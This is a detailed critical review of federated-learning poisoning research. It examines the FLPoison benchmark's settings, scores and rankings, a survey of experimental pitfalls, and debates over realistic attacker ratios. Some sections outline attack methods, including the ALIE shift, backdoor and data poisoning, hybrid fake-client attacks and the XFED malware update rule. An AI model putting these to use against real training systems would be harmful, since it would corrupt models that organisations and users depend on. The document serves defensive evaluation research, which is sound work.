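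The learning rate drops to a hundredth of its value halfway through training and to a hundredth of that after 80% of the rounds. This schedule is unusually steep, and the model barely changes in the last fifth of the run. The schedule could also favour some attacks. ALIE, IPM and MinMax calculate malicious updates from the honest ones, so the malicious updates shrink as the learning rate falls. Random noise of a fixed size wouldn't shrink, and by the end it would be 10,000 times larger relative to honest updates than at the start. A rule that checks the length of each update would detect the noise easily, but plain averaging would have no protection against it.

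Zhang and colleagues set the defences' own hyperparameters by following the original papers as closely as they could, and stored each method's values in a folder of configuration files. This is the "defaults" rule, with an important exception for some defences that filter strictly. These converged slowly on non-IID data, so they ran with a lower learning rate, set in a separate script.

The exception of a lower learning rate for some defences is reasonable, since we learn little from testing a defence that never converges. But a lower rate also changes how quickly an attack can do damage, so the right baseline for those defences is plain averaging at the same rate.

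The general settings name neither a seed nor a number of repeated runs.

### The code

The code has three layers, and a user can change one without rewriting the others.

The federated learning layer contains the clients, the server and a coordinator that sets up the training. Clients and server share a base class with the basic training and testing functions. FedSGD, FedAvg and FedOpt are interchangeable parts of this layer, although Zhang and colleagues ran the benchmark with only two of them. Anyone rebuilding it from the paper will need to correct a sign error in the pseudocode for FedSGD and FedOpt. The server should add the clients' average change to the old model, but the pseudocode subtracts it, which would undo their training.

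In the attack layer, an attack can intervene at four points: in the data, during local training, after local training, or when the client sends its update. BadNets changes only the data, while a combined attack can use several points. For data poisoning, one component controls whether a batch is poisoned and another applies the trigger or false labels.

The aggregation layer collects the updates, applies the chosen defence and returns the result to the server. Some defences, such as FLTrust, need a dataset with the same distribution as the training data, which the layer can also supply. A new attack or defence registers itself with the framework, so its designer doesn't have to edit a central list.

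FLPoison adds the trigger to data that its code has already preprocessed, which may be a weakness. Dao and colleagues found that most published attack code adds the trigger after normalisation. They consider this a mistake because a real attacker puts a patch on the image itself, before the model's owner rescales anything. If FLPoison's preprocessing includes normalisation, the patch in its tests could have pixel values that no real image can produce. Such a patch might be easier to learn than a realistic one, which would make the attack success rates too high for every defence.

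FLPoison is also limited in practice by its speed, because it trains its simulated clients one after another, whereas BackFed trains several at once. Dao and colleagues, who developed BackFed, measured it as more than seven times faster with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10 and four graphics processors. This advantage grows with the number of clients, so it should be smaller with the 20 or 50 in FLPoison's experiments.

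Some defences are inherently slow. Zhang and colleagues timed them with LeNet-5 on MNIST and found that DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging, FoolsGold 1,634 times and DeepSight 1.7 million times. These ratios make the defences seem slower than they are, because averaging a small network's parameters takes almost no time. But DeepSight also runs each client's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, which takes longer with larger networks.

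Running time matters mainly because repeating the experiments with different seeds multiplies the number of training runs. Ten repeats of the full grid would take 20,400 runs, while ten repeats of a smaller grid of five attacks and ten defences would take 4,000. Both totals cover the same eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and split.

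## What did FLPoison find, and how firmly do its scores support a ranking?

Zhang and colleagues publish average scores, not the scores of single runs. Each defence's model-poisoning score is averaged over eight attacks and its data-poisoning score over seven, both across four training set-ups (FedSGD and FedOpt, each with IID and non-IID data). The table gives these scores in percent for plain averaging and ten of the 17 defences.

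| Server rule | Model poisoning: accuracy, MNIST | Model poisoning: accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning: accuracy, MNIST | Data poisoning: ASR, MNIST | Data poisoning: accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning: ASR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 18.8 | 71.3 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 86.9 | 53.2 | 69.5 | 17.6 |
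| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 91.5 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 95.3 | 22.2 | 67.8 | 17.9 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 90.1 | 42.4 | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| FoolsGold | 70.3 | – | 49.9 | 47.9 | – | – |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 88.4 | 29.1 | 61.8 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 32.5 | 68.0 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 87.5 | 27.8 | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| Bucketing | 38.5 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 81.2 | 50.3 | 63.1 |

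Under model poisoning, FLTrust ranks first and DnC second on both datasets, although FLTrust has clean data that the other defences lack. The ranking is very different under data poisoning. Krum and Multi-Krum, which were designed to counter model poisoning, keep the ASR on CIFAR-10 below 10%. FLTrust has the lowest ASR on MNIST but only the eighth lowest on CIFAR-10, while DnC does well on CIFAR-10 but badly on MNIST.

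Under model poisoning on MNIST, six defences keep less accuracy than plain averaging, which is no defence at all. They are the last four in the table, plus the trimmed mean (59.1%) and RFA (59.5%). *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) also reports defences doing worse than plain averaging, in a test of the Mimic attack on non-IID digits with five hostile clients out of 25. Plain averaging kept 92.7% accuracy, the median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%.

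The defences' averages under model poisoning also appear to include a run with no attack. For FedSGD on IID digits, the results for attacks average 75.5% across the eight attacks and all the server rules, but the results for defences average 77.9%. The two figures agree if the attack-free run counts as a ninth attack. Including that run raises the weakest rules' averages most. Without it, plain averaging would fall from 62.4% to about 58% on MNIST, while FLTrust's 92.0% would hardly change.

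### Why noise and sign flipping come out near the top

The next table shows the percentage accuracy under each model-poisoning attack, averaged across the server rules. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
| FangAttack | 60.9 | 50.5 | 55.7 |
| Sign flipping | 57.9 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.5 | 50.3 | 58.4 |
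| IPM | 56.4 | 65.5 | 61.0 |
| MinSum | 57.3 | 65.7 | 61.5 |
| MinMax | 60.3 | 65.7 | 63.0 |
| ALIE | 57.6 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| Mimic | 93.7 | 65.5 | 79.6 |

Gaussian noise and sign flipping, the two crudest attacks, rank in the top three alongside FangAttack because of their results on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Gaussian noise is the second-weakest of the eight attacks.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that honest updates come to resemble a normal distribution as training converges, which would make random noise harder to spot. The second is that both attacks can cause large disturbances in defences that look for outliers without using robust statistics. The second is more convincing, because noise small enough to pass for an honest update points in no particular direction and would do little harm.

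Averaging over defences favours attacks that do severe damage to the weak ones. Suppose 18 server rules all reach 75% accuracy without an attack. A crude attack reduces six of them to 10% and leaves the other 12 unchanged, for an average of 53%. A subtle attack lowers all 18 by eight points, for an average of 67%. The crude attack ranks as much stronger, but only the subtle attack would harm a server that uses one of the 12 rules that the crude attack doesn't affect. Something like this probably happened in FLPoison, since Zhang and colleagues note that Krum, the median and RFA cope well with the crude attacks.

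### The trouble with ALIE

The other reason the subtle attacks look weak is the settings. On CIFAR-10, ALIE lowered average accuracy by only about one point. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which introduced the attack, reported that 20% of clients were enough to cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%.

Zhang and colleagues blame the untuned shift $\tau$, but their formula for it is also milder than the one in the 2019 paper. Where FLPoison counts only the honest clients, Baruch and colleagues count all $n$ of them, with $s$ again the number of honest clients the attacker needs on its side:

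$$\tau_{2019}=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-s}{n}\right)$$

With 24 hostile clients out of 50, the original recipe gives a shift of 1.75 instead of 1.43. With four out of 20, it gives 0.39 instead of 0.16, which is more than twice as large. Baruch and colleagues found that a shift of 1 could sometimes give the attacker control of training.

The MNIST results are harder to explain. With IID data, ALIE left accuracy at 88.7% under FedSGD but only 53.1% under FedOpt. Yet about half the clients seem to be hostile under FedSGD, compared with a fifth under FedOpt, where ALIE's shift should also be about nine times smaller. Honest updates may vary more under FedOpt because each client takes several steps per round, and ALIE's shift grows with that variation. A few collapsed runs or a different value in the configuration files could also explain the gap.

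Zhang and colleagues state that every model-poisoning attack did more damage under FedSGD than under FedOpt, but their MNIST results for ALIE contradict this. Averaged over both data splits, accuracy under ALIE was 60.2% with FedSGD and 55.0% with FedOpt.

FLPoison may also understate the strength of the Mimic attack. On non-IID digits, accuracy under Mimic averages about 91% across 18 rules, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues used the attack to bring Krum down to 37%. The average could hide a collapse of Krum alone, and the two studies may have split the data differently. Still, FLPoison's ranking of attacks is best read as a comparison at default settings, and it doesn't show much about how strong each attack could be after a few hours of tuning.

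### Two scores that add accuracy and attack success

To rank backdoor and other targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues combine clean accuracy and ASR into a score called Targeted Attack Impact (TAI). For defences they use Targeted Defence Robustness (TDR):

$$\mathrm{TAI}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}+\mathrm{ASR}$$

$$\mathrm{TDR}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}+1-\mathrm{ASR}$$

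A perfect defence has a TDR of 2. Suppose one defence halves the model's accuracy and stops the attack completely, while another preserves full accuracy and lets the attack succeed half the time. Their scores are

$$0.5+1-0=1.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+1-0.5=1.5.$$

Most users would prefer one of these two models to the other, because the first is wrong far more often on ordinary inputs and the second lets the attacker control the output for half of the triggered inputs.

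The formula also doesn't specify which accuracy goes in the denominator. If it is the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack, a defence loses points for harming ordinary training. If it is the accuracy of the same defence without an attack, a defence that holds a model to 40% accuracy with or without an attack, and lets no attack succeed, scores a perfect 2.

Small differences in TDR can change how the defences rank. With the average attack-free accuracy of 71.2% as the denominator, the CIFAR-10 averages give TDRs of roughly 1.87 for Multi-Krum, 1.80 for Bulyan and DnC, 1.78 for Krum and 1.77 for FLAME. Krum has the second-lowest ASR but ranks fourth on TDR because it loses more accuracy. Four of the five defences are within 0.03 of each other, which is equivalent to three percentage points of ASR.

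TAI changes the order of attacks in a similar way. BadNets is the strongest by any measure, with an average ASR of 73.3% on MNIST and 74.2% on CIFAR-10. Model replacement has the second-highest ASR averaged over the two datasets, at 57.9%, against 51.5% for the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). Zhang and colleagues rank DBA higher because model replacement reduces clean accuracy on MNIST to 69.9%. This lowers its TAI, on the assumption that a backdoor attacker wants to stay unnoticed. For the model's owner, however, the lost accuracy adds to the harm.

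Two of the seven attacks barely worked on CIFAR-10. Label flipping averaged an ASR of 9.1% and alternating minimisation 5.1%. In one of the four set-ups, alternating minimisation averaged 0.1% across the server rules, so it can't have succeeded more than about 3% of the time even under plain averaging. Every defence therefore appears to stop it. Including such attacks brings the defences' averages closer together and makes the absolute ASRs look reassuringly low.

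### Blank cells

FoolsGold has no results on CIFAR-10, and DeepSight has none for data poisoning on that dataset. Zhang and colleagues print dashes for these scores and attribute the errors to hyperparameters that didn't adapt to the new dataset. The missing averages would have covered 88 of the 2,040 settings. DeepSight's model-poisoning score on CIFAR-10, 52.9%, equals the mean of three set-ups, so a fourth seems to be missing.

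Leaving a defence's failed runs out of its average can improve its ranking. Zhang and colleagues list FoolsGold among the five best defences against model poisoning on IID data, with an accuracy of about 80%. That figure covers only MNIST, where accuracies are much higher, while the other defences' figures include CIFAR-10, where no accuracy exceeded 77%. On IID MNIST data, FoolsGold averaged 79.3%, and at least eight other defences did better, including SignGuard, Auror and CRFL, which are missing from the list of five. A fair table would rank the defences separately on each dataset and record a crash as a failure under the stated tuning rule.

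### Bucketing scores below no defence at all

Bucketing is the worst rule in both parts of the benchmark. Under data poisoning on MNIST, its accuracy is 48.4%, compared with 89.6% for plain averaging, and its ASR is also higher. Its designers proposed it as an improvement to existing rules, so either the method fails under FLPoison's conditions or something went wrong in the test.

The conditions were certainly unfavourable. Karimireddy and colleagues point out the cost of averaging clients in groups before applying Krum: one hostile client contaminates its whole bucket, so buckets of $s$ clients can multiply the hostile share by up to $s$. With 24 hostile clients out of 50 and buckets of two, the chance that a bucket is clean is

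$$\frac{26}{50}\times\frac{25}{49}\approx 27\%,$$

and Krum has to choose among vectors of which about three quarters are contaminated.

Karimireddy and colleagues therefore set the bucket size to $s=\lfloor\delta_{\max}/\delta\rfloor$, where $\delta$ is the adversary ratio and $\delta_{\max}$ is the highest ratio the second rule can tolerate. For Krum, $\delta_{\max}$ must be below 25%, so at an adversary ratio of 20% the formula gives buckets of one, which leave the updates unchanged. For the median or RFA, $\delta_{\max}$ can be almost 50%, so their theory would allow buckets of two at the same ratio.

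*Fixing by Mixing* (2023), which proposes a rival method, adds that bucketing isn't guaranteed to make the updates more alike in every round, even when all clients are honest. An attacker could exploit the rounds when it doesn't.

None of this explains the size of bucketing's failure, however. In the FedOpt tests on IID digits, four of the 20 clients are hostile. The server rules averaged 98.5% without an attack, so bucketing must have reached at least 72% even if every other rule scored 100%. Under data poisoning, bucketing averaged 57.7%, although most of those attackers try to preserve clean accuracy and Krum on its own kept 96.8%. With buckets of two, at least six of the ten buckets are clean in every round. Krum should usually select a clean bucket when the poisoned ones look very different, and if they look similar, selecting a poisoned one shouldn't halve the accuracy.

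A mistake in the settings therefore seems likely. Larger buckets would leave fewer clean ones, and Krum might also be using the wrong number of neighbours after bucketing reduces the number of vectors. Conclusions about bucketing should wait until someone has checked the configuration and then run bucketing with the median or RFA at a low adversary ratio.

### How many attackers, and which algorithm

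In a separate test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences with 5, 10 and 24 hostile clients out of 50, and averaged the results over the four training set-ups. As the share of hostile clients rose from 10% to 48%, accuracy fell by 15% under Gaussian noise, 31% under FangAttack and 35% under sign flipping. Accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, about 20% with FLAME, and only about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. Under the three data-poisoning attacks, the attack success rate (ASR) rose by between 4% and 37%. It rose most with FLTrust and DnC, and stayed lowest with FLAME.

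DnC may be less stable than the ratio test suggests. The test used only MNIST, but its three model-poisoning attacks were the ones with the best overall averages on CIFAR-10. It left out MinSum and MinMax, the strongest attacks on non-IID MNIST in the main experiment. DnC averaged 66.1% over all the attacks on non-IID MNIST under FedSGD, so some of the omitted attacks probably hurt it badly.

The same test undermines the paper's explanation for why model poisoning is stronger under FedSGD. Zhang and colleagues argue that the server aggregates more often, which lets small deviations accumulate. But the main experiment also seems to have had a much higher proportion of attackers under FedSGD. On MNIST, moving from FedOpt to FedSGD lowered average accuracy by 9 points under Gaussian noise, 8 under FangAttack and 22 under sign flipping. Each of these drops is smaller than the loss from adding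 attackers in the separate test, so the higher proportion of attackers could account for the whole difference.

For data poisoning, the mismatch has the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues find that most of these attacks work better under FedOpt, where several local steps per round help embed the attacker's goal. On MNIST, five of the seven had a higher ASR under FedOpt despite the smaller share of hostile clients. The advantage would probably have been larger with equal shares, so this conclusion is fairly safe for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, only three of the seven had a higher ASR under FedOpt.

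### The drop on non-IID data

Most defences did much worse when clients' data differed. The table shows average accuracy in percent under model poisoning with FedSGD on MNIST.

| | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| All rules, no attack | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| Plain averaging | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 |
| FLAME | 94.4 | 55.0 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 |

The split alone lowered scores by only about three points, so most of the drop comes from the attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defences exist for non-IID data. Their MNIST results support this for every rule except FLTrust, which uses clean data.

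The conclusion does not fully hold for CIFAR-10 under FedOpt. Between IID and non-IID data, DnC fell from 76.5% to 75.4% and the median from 71.7% to 71.0%, while four other defences did slightly or clearly better on non-IID data. The reason could be fewer attackers, larger updates or the network, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

Zhang and colleagues also write that Gaussian noise and sign flipping are more effective with IID data. For Gaussian noise, this is true only on MNIST. Under sign flipping, accuracy was lower with non-IID data in all four comparisons. On MNIST under FedOpt, it was 81.4% with IID data and 56.6% with non-IID data, a far bigger gap than non-IID data causes without an attack.

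### Which differences are larger than chance

The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. Karimireddy and colleagues' Mimic test gives some idea of how large the error bars might have been. Accuracy in that test varied between runs by at most 0.3 points with IID data, but with non-IID data it varied by 6.8 points for Krum and 9.3 for RFA.

Averaging over many settings reduces this noise. If every non-IID run in FLPoison had a standard deviation of 9.3 points and all errors were independent, two defences' averages would need to differ by about three points under model poisoning, or about three and a half points for ASR under data poisoning, before chance became an unlikely explanation. These thresholds are probably too low, because runs that share a data split have correlated errors and a single collapse can move an average by several points.

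Under model poisoning, FLTrust leads DnC by 8.7 points on MNIST, which passes easily, and by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10, which doesn't pass. The CIFAR-10 lead comes from one set-up, FedSGD with non-IID data, where FLTrust was 17 points ahead. DnC was ahead in both comparisons under FedOpt.

DnC and FLAME differ by 0.3 points of ASR on CIFAR-10. This near-tie conceals larger differences that cancel out:

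| ASR on CIFAR-10 (%) | DnC | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, IID | 16.6 | 12.3 |
| FedSGD, non-IID | 26.4 | 17.7 |
| FedOpt, IID | 9.8 | 21.4 |
| FedOpt, non-IID | 17.7 | 20.3 |

FLAME did better with one algorithm and DnC with the other, and on MNIST FLAME's ASR was 31 points lower than DnC's. The 0.3-point difference is therefore no basis for calling either the better defence.

Zhang and colleagues name FLAME as the most effective defence against data poisoning. Averaged over both datasets, the attack success rate was 19.1% for Krum, 19.6% for Bulyan, 20.1% for FLAME and 20.6% for Multi-Krum, so FLAME does not stand out on this measure. It is more accurate than Krum and Bulyan, by about seven points on MNIST, but Multi-Krum comes close to it on both accuracy and attack success.

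The scores support a coarser grouping more firmly than a ranking. Five defences kept more accuracy than plain averaging under model poisoning in all eight combinations of dataset, algorithm and split: FLTrust, DnC, FLAME, the median and norm clipping. Six lowered the average ASR in all eight: Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, SignGuard, DnC and FLAME. Only DnC and FLAME are in both groups, although a few of their margins are under two points. This overlap and the low ASRs for Krum and its relatives support the finding that a defence built for one kind of poisoning can work against the other.

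These are still averages over attacks, so they don't show how any defence performs against the attack that damages it most. Computing time may also matter in choosing between the two. DnC was among the slowest rules in the timing test, while Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, RFA and the median took only 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. Zhang and colleagues count FLAME and FLTrust among the effective defences that need less computation.

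## Which assumptions about federated deployment change the verdict?

A defence that looks essential in one federated setting can look unnecessary in another. FLPoison tested its defences on 20 or 50 clients, of which a fifth or apparently almost half were hostile, and every client took part in every round. This setup resembles cross-silo federated learning, in which a few institutions such as banks or hospitals train a model together. Cross-device learning, as in phone keyboards, has thousands to billions of clients, and the server samples only a few of them each round.

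### Six pitfalls in 50 papers

Khan and colleagues recorded how 50 papers on federated defences set up their experiments, and identified six common pitfalls. The last column gives the likely effect of each pitfall.

| Pitfall | How common it is | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% rely on MNIST | Defences look stronger |
| IID client data | About 50% | Defences look stronger |
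| Slow training algorithm | About 40% use FedSGD | Attacks look stronger |
| Limited settings | Only 24% test the cross-device setting | Attacks often look stronger |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | Defences look stronger |
| Global accuracy only | Only 4% report per-client results | Uneven harm stays hidden |

The abstract's claim that around 30% of the papers use only MNIST needs correcting. In the paper's own list of the 50, six use only MNIST (12%) and 35 use it alone or with other datasets (70%).

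Khan and colleagues warn that these pitfalls create a false sense of security. Easy data and weak attacks do, but a slow algorithm or a small federation helps the attacker, so a defence that fails under those conditions may still be good enough in other deployments.

### What changed in the re-tests

To measure the effects, Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences, usually with 20% of clients hostile. Their main attack belongs to the same family as FLPoison's FangAttack but is tailored to the trimmed mean.

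With FedAvg and a trimmed mean, this attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by at most two points. On CIFAR-10 the drop reached 50%. The two tests also used different networks, so the dataset may not explain all of the difference, but a paper that tested only MNIST would have reported an almost perfect defence.

FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without a false alarm, even after the researchers added slight noise to the data. On FEMNIST, where each client has one person's handwriting, it flagged no clients and so missed every attacker. This is probably because honest updates differ more from one another on FEMNIST, which makes hostile ones harder to distinguish.

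The training algorithm mattered too. With 20 of 100 clients hostile, the attack lowered a trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST from 92% to 80% over 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. With FedAvg, accuracy reached 98% within 50 rounds, and the attack lowered it only to 96%. This supports the idea that fast training leaves attackers less time. It is stronger evidence than FLPoison's comparison of FedSGD with FedOpt, in which the adversary ratio also changed. But Khan and colleagues tuned FedAvg carefully and copied the FedSGD set-up from earlier papers, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

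### Two kinds of non-IID data

About half of the surveyed papers use non-IID data, but they create it in different ways. One popular method sorts clients into as many groups as there are classes and assigns each group a different class. The group gets a large share of that class and a little of every other, and its clients divide this data at random. Every client therefore has data similar to that of several others, whereas a Dirichlet split gives each client its own mix of classes.

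Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST with a trimmed mean. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Split | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, almost IID | 89 | 84 |
| Groups, most skewed | 84 | 75 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ | 88 | 80 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ | 86 | 59 |

Accuracy without an attack is a poor guide to how hard a split will be to defend. With no attack, the more skewed Dirichlet split looks slightly easier than the most skewed group split, but under attack its accuracy is 16 points lower than the group split's. A stronger attack that adapts its direction to the data lowered accuracy further, to 51%.

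The researchers prefer the Dirichlet method partly because it gives clients very different amounts of data, as real datasets do. FLPoison also uses a Dirichlet split but gives each client the same amount of data, so it lacks this feature.

### Accuracy for whom?

A global accuracy of 66% can mean that every client gets a mediocre model, or that some get a good one and others a useless one. Khan and colleagues measured individual clients' accuracies on FEMNIST with a trimmed mean. Without an attack, these clustered around the global accuracy of 82%, but varied a lot. Under attack, global accuracy fell to 66%, and most clients' accuracies were below that.

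Rare classes cause a similar problem. The researchers removed 90% of the training images from every CIFAR-10 class except one and again trained with a trimmed mean.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, overall | 71 | 43 |
| Imbalanced data, overall | 68 | 48 |
| Imbalanced data, average over classes | 52 | 27 |

Overall accuracy fell by 20 points on the imbalanced data instead of 28, which makes the attack look milder. Most of that difference comes from the common class, which still scored 64% under attack. The class averages imply that accuracy on the other nine classes fell from about 48% to 23%. A defence comparison on imbalanced data should therefore report the average accuracy over classes, and ideally also the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients.

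### When plain averaging seems to be enough

For a test closer to real cross-device learning, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round. The attack did serious damage when 20% of users were hostile. They then tried hostile shares from 0.1% to 10% and concluded that plain averaging was unaffected below 5%, though elsewhere they put the limit at 2%.

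Sampling can't fully explain the result, because with 2% hostile users, about 64% of rounds would include at least one. A more likely reason is that the attack was mild, since it is designed to keep hostile updates close enough to honest ones to get past a trimmed mean. A model poisoner facing plain averaging doesn't need that limit and could send an enormous update. The server also used Adam, which rescales its steps and may have limited the damage. So the result shows that one attack fails at low ratios, but it doesn't show that averaging is safe.

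The size of the federation also rules out some defences. Over the 1,500 rounds of the Stack Overflow experiment, the server made 75,000 selections from 342,477 users, so the average user took part 0.2 times. FLDetector needs several recent updates from each client and would almost never have them. FedRecover, the third defence in the study, has the same problem because it repairs a poisoned model after training by using stored updates to estimate what honest clients would have sent. Even in a small federation, it reached only about 76% on FEMNIST, while retraining from scratch with the honest clients reached about 80% for the same amount of client work.

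### The case for very low adversary ratios

The argument that most research assumes far too many attackers comes from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), which studied only untargeted attacks. The team included researchers at Google, which uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard. Two of the team later worked on the survey by Khan and colleagues.

When Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote, leading attack papers assumed that up to 25% of clients were hostile, and defence papers up to 50%. Gboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They estimate that an attacker who bought phones would pay about $25 for each, then have to gain full control of them, evade detection and keep up with changes to the app. An attacker with that access could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud than by poisoning the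 model.

They consider eight combinations of what an attacker can change, what the attacker knows and whether the attack adapts during training. They regard only two as realistic:

- A data poisoner alters the examples on some devices once, before training, and never sees the model being trained. They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of clients.
- A model poisoner breaks into devices, sees the current model whenever the server selects one of them, and adjusts the hostile updates each time. This is much harder, so the limit is about 0.01%.

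These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices. For Gboard, compromising 0.01% of devices would still mean compromising 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging at these ratios, in percent. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clients (per round) | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
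|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even undefended cross-device learning is highly robust, but their results are less reassuring. Model poisoning reduced accuracy by 10 points on FEMNIST and 9 on Purchase, although the paper's results section puts the FEMNIST loss at only about 2 points. They also argue that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially and be hard to notice. Some attackers might aim for such a fall. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that steers a model towards a chosen loss of accuracy, such as 10%, with fewer malicious clients.

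The ratios are also hard to simulate, because 0.01% of a federation of 1,000 or 5,000 clients is less than one client. The CIFAR-10 and Purchase results must therefore rely on some approximation.

A bigger problem is that the score, like ByzFL's, is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. Against plain averaging, the simulated model poisoner multiplies its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, and the paper acknowledges that selecting one such client is enough to ruin the model. With about three attackers among 34,000 clients and 50 clients per round, an attacker would appear in only about two of the 500 rounds. The model has usually learned a lot by then, so its score can be high even if the final model is useless. A company that tests each version and keeps old copies could go back to the best one, but that recovery would be due to the testing rather than to plain averaging.

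The chance that a round includes at least one attacker also rises with the number of clients selected. It is $1-(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the adversary ratio and $n$ the number of clients. At $q=0.01\%$, the chance is 0.5% for 50 clients but 39% for 5,000, the upper end Shejwalkar and colleagues give for production systems. Plain averaging would therefore be risky for a very large service even if the ratio is as low as they say.

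### Are simple defences enough?

Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were hostile. Norm clipping did about as well as the other two and needs far less computation when many clients take part. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% hostile clients, accuracy fell by less than 5% with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two.

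At such low ratios, a defence's effect on honest training can matter more than its effect on attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 1,000 clients and no attack:

| Server rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging, norm clipping, trimmed mean | 86.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2 |
| DnC | 86.1 |
| Median | 84.2 |
| Bulyan | 81.1 |
| Krum | 46.9 |

Krum would constantly reduce clean-data accuracy by 40 points to prevent an attack whose damage norm clipping limits to about one point. If half the clients were hostile, that loss might be worth accepting for a rule that actually stopped the attack.

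The 2022 conclusion concerns untargeted attacks, and there is good reason not to extend it to backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences of the time. In FLPoison, norm clipping barely lowered the average success rate of backdoor attacks, although those tests had far more attackers than a phone keyboard deployment is likely to have.

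### Replies: fake clients and malware

The low ratios depend on each hostile client being a real device that somebody had to break into. An attacker who can register fake clients doesn't need to break into any devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated this and answered that a company that can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that before it uses federated learning.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, treat the two cases as ends of a spectrum. They agree that services such as Gboard and Siri can keep fake clients out, which leaves attackers with under 1% of clients. Apps built on third-party software may be less well protected, and fake clients could make up more than 10% of their clients.

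They also tested a hybrid attack, in which the attacker breaks into a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The table shows results for the median defence on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients hostile. Each accuracy figure is the median, over five seeds, of the highest accuracy reached in training.

| Attackers | Accuracy (%) | Assumed cost |
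|---|---|---|
| 200 compromised devices | 10.6 | $20,000 |
| 251 fake clients | 32.8 | $251 |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | 13.3 | $250 |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | 11.5 | $500 |

One compromised device and a batch of fake clients did nearly as much damage as 200 compromised devices. The cost estimates are based on the assumptions that an attacker can rent any hacked device for $1 and that 1% of those devices run the app, so only the rough ratios between the costs are informative.

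Norm clipping also looks much weaker at these ratios. With 10% of clients hostile, the accuracy of a model trained with it peaked at 52.5% against fake clients and 41.7% against compromised ones. The same kind of network reached 86.6% without an attack in the 2022 study, on a somewhat milder split. So the claim that norm clipping is enough depends on keeping fake clients out.

In another attack, from *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), each malicious client creates five to nine fake clients. If 4 of 100 clients are malicious and each adds five fakes, the hostile share rises from 4% to 20% (24 of 120). In the experiments, adding fakes made the attack more successful, but adding real malicious clients had a more immediate effect.

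Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, doubt that fake clients would get past a service's checks, and propose malware instead. Most strong attacks need the hostile devices to exchange information, which is hard to organise and easy to detect. In XFED, each infected device works alone. It computes its honest update $g_i$ and pushes it backwards:

$$\tilde g_i=g_i-\mu\,\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}$$

The device chooses $\mu$ based on how much the global model changed in earlier rounds, which every selected client can see. The aim is to move as far as possible without standing out from honest clients.

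With 20% of clients hostile, this attack lowered accuracy on MNIST by between 7 and 81 points, depending on the server rule. Only FLTrust, which has clean data, consistently resisted it. The attack also outperformed other attacks in most tests with 50,000 clients, of which the server sampled 500 per round. With 20% of clients hostile, each round includes about 100 attackers, so sampling gives hardly any protection.

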